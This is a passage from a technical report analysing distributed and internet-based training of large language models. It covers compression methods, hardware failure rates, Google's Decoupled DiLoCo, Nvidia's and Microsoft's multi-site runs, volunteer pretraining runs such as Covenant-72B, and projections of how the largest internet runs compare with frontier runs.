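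The transfer loses no information, but the restriction could still limit what the model learns. Ramasinghe and colleagues expect little harm because, under AdamW, the matrices that produce each layer's output tend to settle into a few directions anyway. They also let the shared directions shift slowly during training. The restriction did no measurable harm when they trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, close to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Validation loss was 2.528 with compression and 2.534 without it.

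They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 Nvidia L4 chips in four regions, with 60 to 350 megabits per second between stages. With compression, the run processed tokens as fast as one using the same number of chips in a single region, and it reached similar losses in the same time. Without compression, the four-region run was 13 times slower. But the L4 is a modest chip, and the single-region machines had connections of only 16 to 27 gigabits per second, far slower than those in a frontier cluster.

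A second comparison uses a baseline that is even easier to match. Over simulated 80-megabit connections, a compressed model of 2 billion parameters trained at 592 tokens per second, compared with 603 for the "centralised" version over simulated 100-gigabit connections. By the 6ND rule, the centralised speed is about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second across eight A10G chips, less than a quarter of the theoretical peak of one chip. Compression therefore removes the network bottleneck in this system, but the comparison doesn't show that the system matches an efficient cluster.

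Avraham and colleagues, also at Pluralis, have since completed a full training run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model over the internet. They split the model into seven stages and compressed activations about 100-fold. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Its throughput, relative to the advertised speed of its chips, was 63 per cent of the published figure for an efficient H100 cluster training Llama 3.1 8B, so it would need about 1.6 times as much chip capacity to match the cluster's speed.

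Most of the waiting was in the five middle stages, where volunteers supplied most of the machines. A typical machine there spent 139 milliseconds waiting for data for every 276 milliseconds it spent computing. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own datacentre machines, which waited much less. Some of the lost efficiency comes from saving memory, because machines discard their activations after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. This raises the arithmetic from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

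The run's loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. Both runs used the same compression and kept copies of each stage in line by averaging 5 per cent of the weights every 20 steps. The gap therefore reflects unreliable machines and connections, but not any learning lost to the compression or averaging. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The compute-equivalent penalty of the whole arrangement, compared with an ordinary model on a single cluster, is still unknown.

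Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) claim in *ResBM* to compress activations 128-fold without significantly slowing learning. They work at Macrocosmos, another company that promotes decentralised training. Their model has a small network on each side of a boundary, one to compress the activations and one to expand them, and both learn along with the rest of the model. A reduced version of the running total still passes straight through, because earlier attempts that compressed it carelessly made training much worse.

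Aboudib and colleagues also found that Muon, one of the improvements to DiLoCo, makes activations harder to compress, because models trained with it spread their activations over more directions than those trained with AdamW. They therefore take AdamW as the standard to match, although Muon learned faster in their uncompressed tests. A single cluster could use Muon, so matching AdamW does not show that a compressed pipeline learns as well as a single cluster.

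### Dividing a model by expert

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, offer another way to split the parameters. Many of their layers contain a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. An owner could place different experts at different sites, so that no site has to hold them all. Epoch AI lists two projects that divide models this way, *learning@home* (2020) and *SPES* (2025).

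Sending tokens to experts at other sites creates much more traffic than a pipeline does. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts. A token that needs an expert at another site in every one of those layers makes 58 round trips, or 116 crossings, in the forward pass alone, compared with one crossing at a pipeline boundary. At 50 milliseconds each, 116 crossings take 5.8 seconds. Avraham and colleagues note that even inside a datacentre, DeepSeek's engineers limited how many machines each token could visit.

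Sites can avoid these trips if each one stores all the experts but trains only some of them, and they exchange the updated experts from time to time. A site then needs 2 bytes for every parameter in the model, but the other 14 only for those it trains. For DeepSeek-V3, each site would need at least about 1.3 terabytes of memory, compared with 10.7 for full training. However, each expert learns only from the text at the sites that train it, unless the owner accepts the extra traffic needed to bring it more.

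## Breakdowns, slow machines and mixed hardware

The calculations so far assume that every chip works all the time and at the same speed. In a large run, some chip fails every few hours. Data parallelism needs a gradient from every replica at every step, so one failed chip stops all the others until the operators replace it. A single straggler, a chip that still works but runs slowly, can slow down thousands of others, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

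Synchronising infrequently does not solve this, because the original DiLoCo needs all the replicas for every merge. If one site breaks down, the others soon have to stop.

### How often a run fails

If chips fail independently and any failure stops the run, then

F = f / N

F is the average time between failures of the whole run, f is the average time between failures of one chip, and N is the number of chips. Doubling the number of chips halves the run's average time between failures.

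Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. The unexpected ones happened every 3.1 hours on average, which is equivalent to one per chip about every 5.8 years. Meta confirmed or suspected a hardware fault in about 78 per cent of them, and most of the others were software bugs or network faults.

Other runs show how much f varies. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble almost every week on only 480 chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's failure rate for a later run on about 32,000 chips and an estimate for about 98,000. The table converts these figures into years between failures for each chip, assuming eight chips per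 server where Meta counts servers.

| Run | Chips | Time between failures | Years per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM360 K2 (hardware only) | 480 | about a week | 9 |
| Meta job cited in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Later Meta run | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta's estimate | 98,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

### What each failure costs

During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. After a failure, the operators have to find the faulty machine, replace it, restart the run from the last checkpoint and repeat any work done since then. If this takes an average time R, the share of time left for useful training is 1 − R/F.

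Well-run clusters lose little training time. Meta spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training with Llama 3.1 405B, and 95 to 97 per cent in the later run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 chips.

Much of the remaining loss comes from searching for the fault. At ByteDance, a failure with a clear error message takes about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. A run that hangs may show no sign of trouble until a timer expires after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to find one set of machines that was silently producing wrong results. Repeating lost work matters less than it used to, because ByteDance's system can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 per cent. *SCOUT* (2026) likewise describes diagnosis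 as the new bottleneck once a system saves frequent checkpoints in memory.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger size took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. That failure rate may be too pessimistic. At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 chips, a cluster of 98,000 would fail about every 51 minutes and train for 80 per cent of the time.

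### Stopping one replica instead of all

Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by letting the healthy replicas continue. They divided about 98,000 chips in four neighbouring buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 chips each. When a chip fails, its replica drops out and the other 11 continue with data parallelism. After the repair, the returning replica copies the current weights from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero at the end of that step, and all 12 then apply the same combined correction and start the next step with identical weights.

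They calculate that this cuts the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raises useful time from 44 to 80 per cent. In their one short test at full scale, the run stopped for about three minutes when they shut down a replica and for another 100 seconds when it returned. Stalls of that length would give about 72 per cent useful time. The 80 per cent figure depends on two fixes that they have not yet tested at that scale.

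Dropping replicas did not harm learning in tests with 256 chips, even when three replicas at a time were missing for thousands of steps. But the method still exchanges gradients at every step, so it needs the fast network that Meta built between its buildings.

*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each group of chips some of the other groups' data, so that the remaining groups can supply a failed group's share of the gradient. In simulations with up to 600,000 chips, training took 40 to 50 per cent less time than with traditional replication. But the duplicated work requires two to three times as much computation, so the method makes sense only where failures would otherwise waste most of the run.

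### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets replicas keep training without each other, even when they are far apart and synchronise rarely. It calls each independently training group of chips a learner. A central synchroniser, running on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version of the model. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the model is sent in fragments. In Google's experiments, each fragment was due to be merged once every 24 steps.

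1. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data and never waits for the others. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum. In most of the experiments, one learner is enough.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. The merged fragment must be back within two training steps. If a step takes 5 seconds, gathering the quorum 1 second and synchronising 4 seconds, then 2 × 5 − (1 + 4) = 5 seconds are spare. This grace period can use most of them.
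4. The synchroniser fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported and combines the changes, giving each learner a weight of tokens × (tokens ÷ steps).
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends out the new fragment. Each learner replaces its own version with it and carries on.

If learner A has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps and learner B has processed 12 million in 12 steps, A's weight is twice B's. If B had taken 24 smaller steps to process its 12 million tokens, its weight would be a quarter of A's.

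Google also changed how the synchroniser averages the learners' changes. These point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel out, so a plain average of eight changes is only about 35 per cent as long as a single change. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

A learner that stops briefly resumes with slightly old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. One that stops for longer copies the weights and optimiser state from another learner, which keeps training during the copy.

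### Goodput in simulated failures

To measure the benefit, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates runs in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. The table shows the resulting goodput. Elastic data parallelism continues with fewer chips after a failure, but all chips must pause while the system reconfigures.

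| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Because a failure stops only one learner, M learners sharing N chips have about the same goodput as a single group of N/M chips. Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips reach 88 per cent goodput, as does one elastic group of 150,000 chips. In Google's announcement, Douillard compares this 88 per cent with 27 per cent for data parallelism, but elastic data parallelism, at 58 per cent, is the fairer baseline.

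Google chose the simulation's failure rate rather than measuring it. At the rate Meta saw with Llama 3.1 405B, a cluster would need about 7 million chips to have a failure every 26 seconds. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that reconfiguring takes tens of seconds, while Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting what any real cluster would lose.

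The owner of a single large cluster could get the same increase in goodput by dividing the cluster into eight learners, so the increase doesn't depend on distance. A wide-area run benefits because failures need not add to the penalty.

### Model quality

Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism at three model sizes, using eight learners and no simulated failures. The table gives average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests.

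| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data parallelism | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Text scores are about equal, but image scores are slightly lower at every size. Scores like these are too noisy to reveal a compute-equivalent penalty of 1.1 or 1.2, so they are consistent with the small losses that other researchers measured with eight replicas.

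Failures did little further harm. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures simulated at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images. A model trained with data parallelism and no failures scored 70.1 and 58.7.

In the nanochat experiment, the damage appeared only after later stages of training. Google also checked for this, by putting the 5-billion-parameter models through a light version of those stages. Without simulated failures, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower than the data-parallel one on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), much higher in mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and about the same in programming. This is some evidence against lasting damage, but the models were far smaller than the largest current ones.

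### Mixed and borrowed chips

Owners who collect chips from several places may end up with different generations of hardware. If every merge has to wait for all learners, the faster ones sit idle until the slowest finishes. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its TPU chips, with four learners on each. The slowest learner was 18 per cent behind the fastest, and Google added another 10 per cent of artificial variation.

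Waiting for all eight learners gave a goodput of 84 per cent. With a quorum of one and no grace period, goodput rose to 100 per cent, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. The synchroniser was usually merging the work of a single learner. Adding the grace period kept goodput at 100 per cent and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

A grace period of up to one step can cover a speed difference of this size. It would not help much if one learner's chips ran at a fifth of the speed of the others, unless the owner gave that learner more chips or smaller batches. Google adjusted the number of chips per learner because the two chip generations had different amounts of memory.

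In another experiment, Google borrowed chips that were free only part of the time. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on four permanent learners, while between one and twelve more joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. The total computation stayed the same, and the extra chips were available for half of it. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut training time by 25 per cent, the maximum possible. With data parallelism, adding the chips made training 2 per cent longer, because it had to stop to send the model to new learners and synchronise over slower connections. Test scores were similar throughout.

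### Smaller owners and slower links

Each of Google's learners is a large group of well-maintained chips, but smaller operators can take much longer to recover from a failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia chips used jointly by five organisations. Only a third of the cluster's automatic recovery sequences succeeded, and median downtime was 1.9 hours.

Slow repairs make it more important to keep failures from spreading. Suppose a run on 16,384 chips at eight sites fails as often as Llama 3.1 405B did, and each repair takes 1.9 hours. If every failure stops all eight sites, only 39 per cent of the computing time is useful. If each failure stops only the site where it happens, each site fails about once every 25 hours and 92 per cent of the computing time is useful. Losing a site's power or connection would still remove an eighth of the computing capacity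 at once, whereas Google's simulation mostly removes small groups of chips.

Slow links also make it harder for a site to rejoin. It has to fetch the weights and optimiser records, which together are about three times the size of the model, within one cycle of 24 steps, or the other sites must wait. For a 405-billion-parameter model with 5.5-second steps and 16-bit numbers, that requires a link of about 147 gigabits per second. At 5 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 65 minutes. The site could instead resume from its own old copy, but Google reserves that for short interruptions.

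A network of hundreds of small contributors is even less like anything Google tested, since its experiments used at most 16 learners. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, the 2-billion-parameter model already did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, with an average text score of 53.9 compared with 55.4. Google expects larger models and more training text to reduce the difference.

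## What actual multi-site runs have achieved

Most of the penalty figures above come from simulations or from models much smaller than today's largest. Companies and volunteer networks have also trained real models across distant sites. Companies with their own fibre report very small efficiency losses but publish few measurements. Groups that train over ordinary internet connections publish much more, but their runs are smaller.

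### A 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical training run far larger than any so far. The design spreads 10 gigawatts of chips over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of dedicated fibre connects the sites.

The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. At 30 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as much as the largest run of the time. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters that uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

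All 23 sites synchronise after every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, which lengthens the run by at most 5 per cent, even if none of the exchange overlaps with computing. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the gradient at 16 bits per parameter takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

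Even so, the network would cost little compared with everything else. The fibre would cost about $290 million to lay and the switches about $120 million, or about $410 million in total. The datacentres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks of chips another $150 billion. The network would therefore add less than half a per cent to construction costs, or less than 0.2 per cent once the chips are included. Because the sites synchronise at every step, the model learns as much from its text as it would in a single cluster.

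The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolates from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each step of the 10-gigawatt run would last 0.27 seconds. A synchronisation of 0.22 seconds per step would then nearly double the length of the run unless it overlapped with computing. More fibre would shorten the transfer but not the signal's travel time, which equals 9 per cent of such a step.

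Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link distant sites only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Links between sites add points of failure, and the owner needs permits in many jurisdictions. Epoch AI did not model a network of a thousand or more small sites, which it thinks would offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them".

### What datacentre owners have reported

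Nvidia has tested the same approach on a real long-distance link. It trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Each site first combined the gradients of its own chips, which reduced the traffic between the cities. The sites then exchanged the results in chunks while the chips kept computing.

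The split run processed text at more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed, and model FLOP utilisation fell from 51 to 49 per cent. Because the two sites synchronised at every step, the model should have learned as much from the same text as it would have at one site, so the only penalty was about 4 per cent more training time.

Nvidia does not state the link's bandwidth, but it must have been high. If the chips were H100s and each batch held 10 million tokens, a step took about 14 seconds. Sending a 680-gigabyte gradient in that time requires about 400 gigabits per second in each direction. The measured round trip of 21 milliseconds was about twice the minimum for 1,000 kilometres of fibre, so real routes and equipment add delay. Epoch AI's design could only just tolerate a doubling of its 24-millisecond delay.

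The test is limited as evidence because Nvidia sells the chips and wrote the software, and because the test used fewer than a fifth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But it directly compares one site with two, using the same model and the same number of chips, and other owners have not published such a comparison.

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several datacentre buildings using data parallelism, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI suspects that there were only two to four buildings, close together and perhaps on one campus. If so, the run is little guide to how much efficiency is lost to distance. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, describes a more spread-out group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, with three about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. It forecast that they would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Google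 also ran Decoupled DiLoCo across four American regions, but compared its speed with that of conventional synchronisation over the same links, not with that of a single cluster.

Microsoft has linked sites over longer distances. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and shares a dedicated fibre network with the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it spread the sites out because land and power are limited. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, describes conventional synchronous training rather than anything like DiLoCo.

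Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the network inside each site connects chips at 800 gigabits per second. Neither account gives the efficiency of a job that uses both sites. Microsoft expects linked sites to finish jobs in weeks instead of months, but that speedup depends on how many more chips they have as well as on how efficiently the sites work together.

Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. If it counts each strand separately, as network operators usually do, that is about a sixth of the fibre in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which makes the design look less extravagant.

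The Chinese network operator China Mobile has worked on training over much slower connections. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that in July 2025 it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit links, using technology developed with China Mobile. It claims 357 times the communication efficiency of standard data parallelism. But sending a model of that size once over such a link takes 29 minutes at 16 bits per parameter, so standard data parallelism is a very weak baseline. The ratio also doesn't measure how close the run came to the speed of a single cluster. In March 2026, 0G Labs said it had begun retraining the model in public and promised to release its checkpoints and benchmark results.

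### Pretraining over the internet

Three of the largest pretraining runs conducted over the internet are INTELLECT-1 (by the start-up Prime Intellect), Consilience 40B (by Nous Research) and Covenant-72B (by Covenant AI). The compute figures in the table come from the 6ND rule, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | Local steps | Compute utilisation |
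|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s | 100 | 82–84% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | not given | 1 | not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s | 30 | 94.5% |

INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 14 machines, each with eight chips. Prime Intellect says links between machines around the world run at 200 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, compared with up to 800 gigabits inside a cluster. The machines computed for 38 minutes at a time between synchronisations. Each synchronisation took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, or 8.3 minutes with all 14 machines taking part according to Lidin and colleagues, so the table gives a range. A time of 8.3 minutes implies an effective speed of about 300 megabits per second for each machine, using the earlier formula for synchronisation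 time.

Consilience 40B used DeMo, one of the compression methods described earlier. Its organisers, like those of INTELLECT-1, chose who could take part.

Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join the Covenant-72B run. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with no more than 20 at a time. In each round, they computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds. The method reached a similar utilisation, 95.7 per cent, when 15 participants trained an 8-billion-parameter model under the same limits on link speed. They computed for 4.5 minutes and exchanged updates for 12 seconds in each round.

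Covenant's 94.5 per cent is the share of each round set aside for computing, not a measure of how much useful work the chips did. In each round, a participant took 30 steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. Twenty participants therefore processed 236 million tokens, which takes about 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A round lasted 1,270 seconds, so the network delivered about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or 5 × 10¹⁴ per chip. That is about a fifth of a B200's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Nvidia's test across two sites reached 49 per cent. One possible reason for the low figure is that the organisers fixed the computing period at 20 minutes, so a participant who finished the 30 steps early may have had to wait.

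The network also discarded some of its work. Because anyone could join, a program called a validator tested whether submitted updates reduced the model's loss, looked for signs that participants had copied each other, and chose which updates to use. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from an average of 16.9 of them, or 69 per cent. If they all had similar hardware, participants did about 1.4 times as much computation as was used to train the model. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that others could quickly replace anyone who left. A firm that owned all its sites would not need to check for cheating, though it might still want spare capacity.

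Changes in participation also affected the training schedule. Developers normally gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, over a run. Fewer participants joined than Covenant AI had planned for, so it held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to leave time to process all the text. When progress began to level off late in the run, Covenant AI lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

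Pluralis tested a harder setting in May and June 2026, splitting its 8.6-billion-parameter model into pipeline stages. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines took part, with about 60 connected at once. More than half had an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090, both consumer graphics cards, and the median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, but the system kept its speed apart from two brief drops. Pluralis provided about 44 machines. The run used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

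All these networks had identifiable organisers. Pluralis admitted each machine through a central server, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Covenant AI coordinated its run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to provide computing. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI later left Bittensor because its founder rejected the network's claim that no single entity controlled it.

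### Why benchmark scores do not isolate the penalty

Lidin and colleagues compared the three internet-trained models with models trained in single clusters. They asked every model the same questions, without giving examples first. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, MMLU covers academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag is the text-continuation test mentioned earlier. The average in the table also includes four other tests.

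| Model | Training | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | single cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | single cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
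| Llama 2 70B | single cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

Two comparisons point in opposite directions, and neither isolates the effect of distance, because the models also differ in training text, architecture and settings. Covenant-72B used slightly less computation than K2 and has a slightly higher average score, which would suggest no penalty. Consilience used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, which would suggest there is one. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing among four answers.

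These differences could easily hide a penalty, as a comparison of two Llama 2 models shows. Both trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the larger one used ten times as much computation and scored 10 points higher on average. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, a compute-equivalent penalty of 1.5 would lower the average by only about 1.8 points. The gap between Covenant-72B and Llama 2 70B is roughly that size, even though Llama 2 70B used 1.8 times as much computation.

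Better training text could easily be worth that much. Covenant-72B trained mainly on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and then on 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, before much of the progress in choosing training text. Covenant AI could have trained on the same material in a single cluster and might have got a better model. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparisons are not fully controlled and attribute Covenant's lower scores on some tests to differences in data and training recipe.

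INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation. But Qwen2.5-Coder specializes in programming, so here too the two models were trained on very different text.

Covenant's chat version shows no clear sign of the delayed damage seen in the small nanochat experiment. It scored lower than K2's chat version on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0), but higher on a harder mathematics test (26.3 against 19.1), and it was much better at following precise instructions. The developers used different material in the later training that produced the two chat versions, which could explain results in either direction.

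There is no single-cluster run on the same text to compare against, so the best estimates of the penalty come from the controlled experiments with smaller models described earlier. Covenant-72B still shows that a large training run over the internet can produce a useful model. Jack Clark judges in his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

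### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, machines spend most of their time generating attempts at problems, and they can do this without communicating with one another. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and some problems. It sends back only its attempts, which the training site uses to update the model.

The machines that generate attempts send little data back to the training site. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, while a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Nearly all the traffic is therefore new weights going out to the machines, which can keep generating with slightly old weights while the new ones arrive. The training site runs each attempt through the current model before learning from it. This takes some extra computation, but less than would be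 lost by leaving the other machines idle.

Generating attempts also needs less memory than training: about 2 bytes per parameter for the weights, plus working space, instead of about 16.

According to Epoch AI, generation takes more chip-hours than the backward pass because a model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each. Training on a finished attempt takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as generating it, but the chips can process all its tokens together.

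INTELLECT-2, also by Prime Intellect, further trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using attempts at problems generated by more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, it was the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as training on them, so about 80 per cent of the computation was easy to spread across sites. The share was this high partly because the system discarded some attempts. It learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all score the same.

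Sending out the weights can still be a bottleneck. *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, in the Bittensor newsletter TAO Daily, describes PULSE, a method Covenant AI uses in its reinforcement learning network, Grail. PULSE sends a patch of about 108 megabytes instead of a 14-gigabyte copy of the model, and each machine uses the patch to reconstruct exactly the same weights. At 200 megabits per second, the full copy would take more than nine minutes to arrive and the patch about four seconds. Covenant AI reports that chips stayed busy about 90 per cent of the time. The 14 gigabytes correspond to about 7 billion parameters, and a larger model would need larger patches.

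These runs do not show that an owner could train a frontier model this way from the start. INTELLECT-2 began with a model that Alibaba had already trained, and reinforcement learning does not make that earlier pretraining easier to spread across sites. Prime Intellect promotes decentralised training but chose a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2.

Still, the share of training that is easy to spread across sites may grow. Epoch AI expects much of the computation in a 10-gigawatt network to go to reinforcement learning and to generating text for later training, and it treats pretraining as the hardest case. If a developer split its computation equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and used 80 per cent of the reinforcement learning share to generate text, it could do 40 per cent of its work on loosely connected machines without DiLoCo or a similar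 method.

### How far internet runs are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

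Published runs from 2026 have not kept up that pace. Growth of 20-fold a year would have multiplied the largest run by about 12 between December 2025 and October 2026, to between 3 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B, which was already under way in December, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Pluralis run that followed was much smaller. If frontier runs have continued to grow 5-fold a year, the gap is now closer to 4,000-fold than 1,000-fold. These runs are too few to establish a new trend, since a single large project could multiply the record several times.

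The networks may also have started further behind than one of Epoch AI's comparisons suggests. Epoch AI gives Covenant's network an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Lidin and colleagues report settings that imply only 8 × 10¹⁶, which makes Fairwater nearly 4,000 times faster. Epoch AI's figure is close to the theoretical maximum for about 24 participants' chips running 8-bit arithmetic, so it probably does not measure useful work.

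To judge how large such networks could become, Epoch AI looked at two existing ones. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as was used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. That is about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used, but well below what current frontier models use.

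Bitcoin gives a much higher figure. Miners have invested about $30 billion in machines and buildings, enough to build a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Their machines can't be used for AI, because the chips perform only one kind of calculation, but the investment shows how much money a decentralised network can attract when it pays participants well. An AI network would need to offer comparable rewards, and its participants would also have to compete with large AI companies for chips.

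Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that internet networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as those of 2025. It says growth could therefore continue at the current rate for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, however, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Growth would have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests, well before internet runs were as large as frontier runs.

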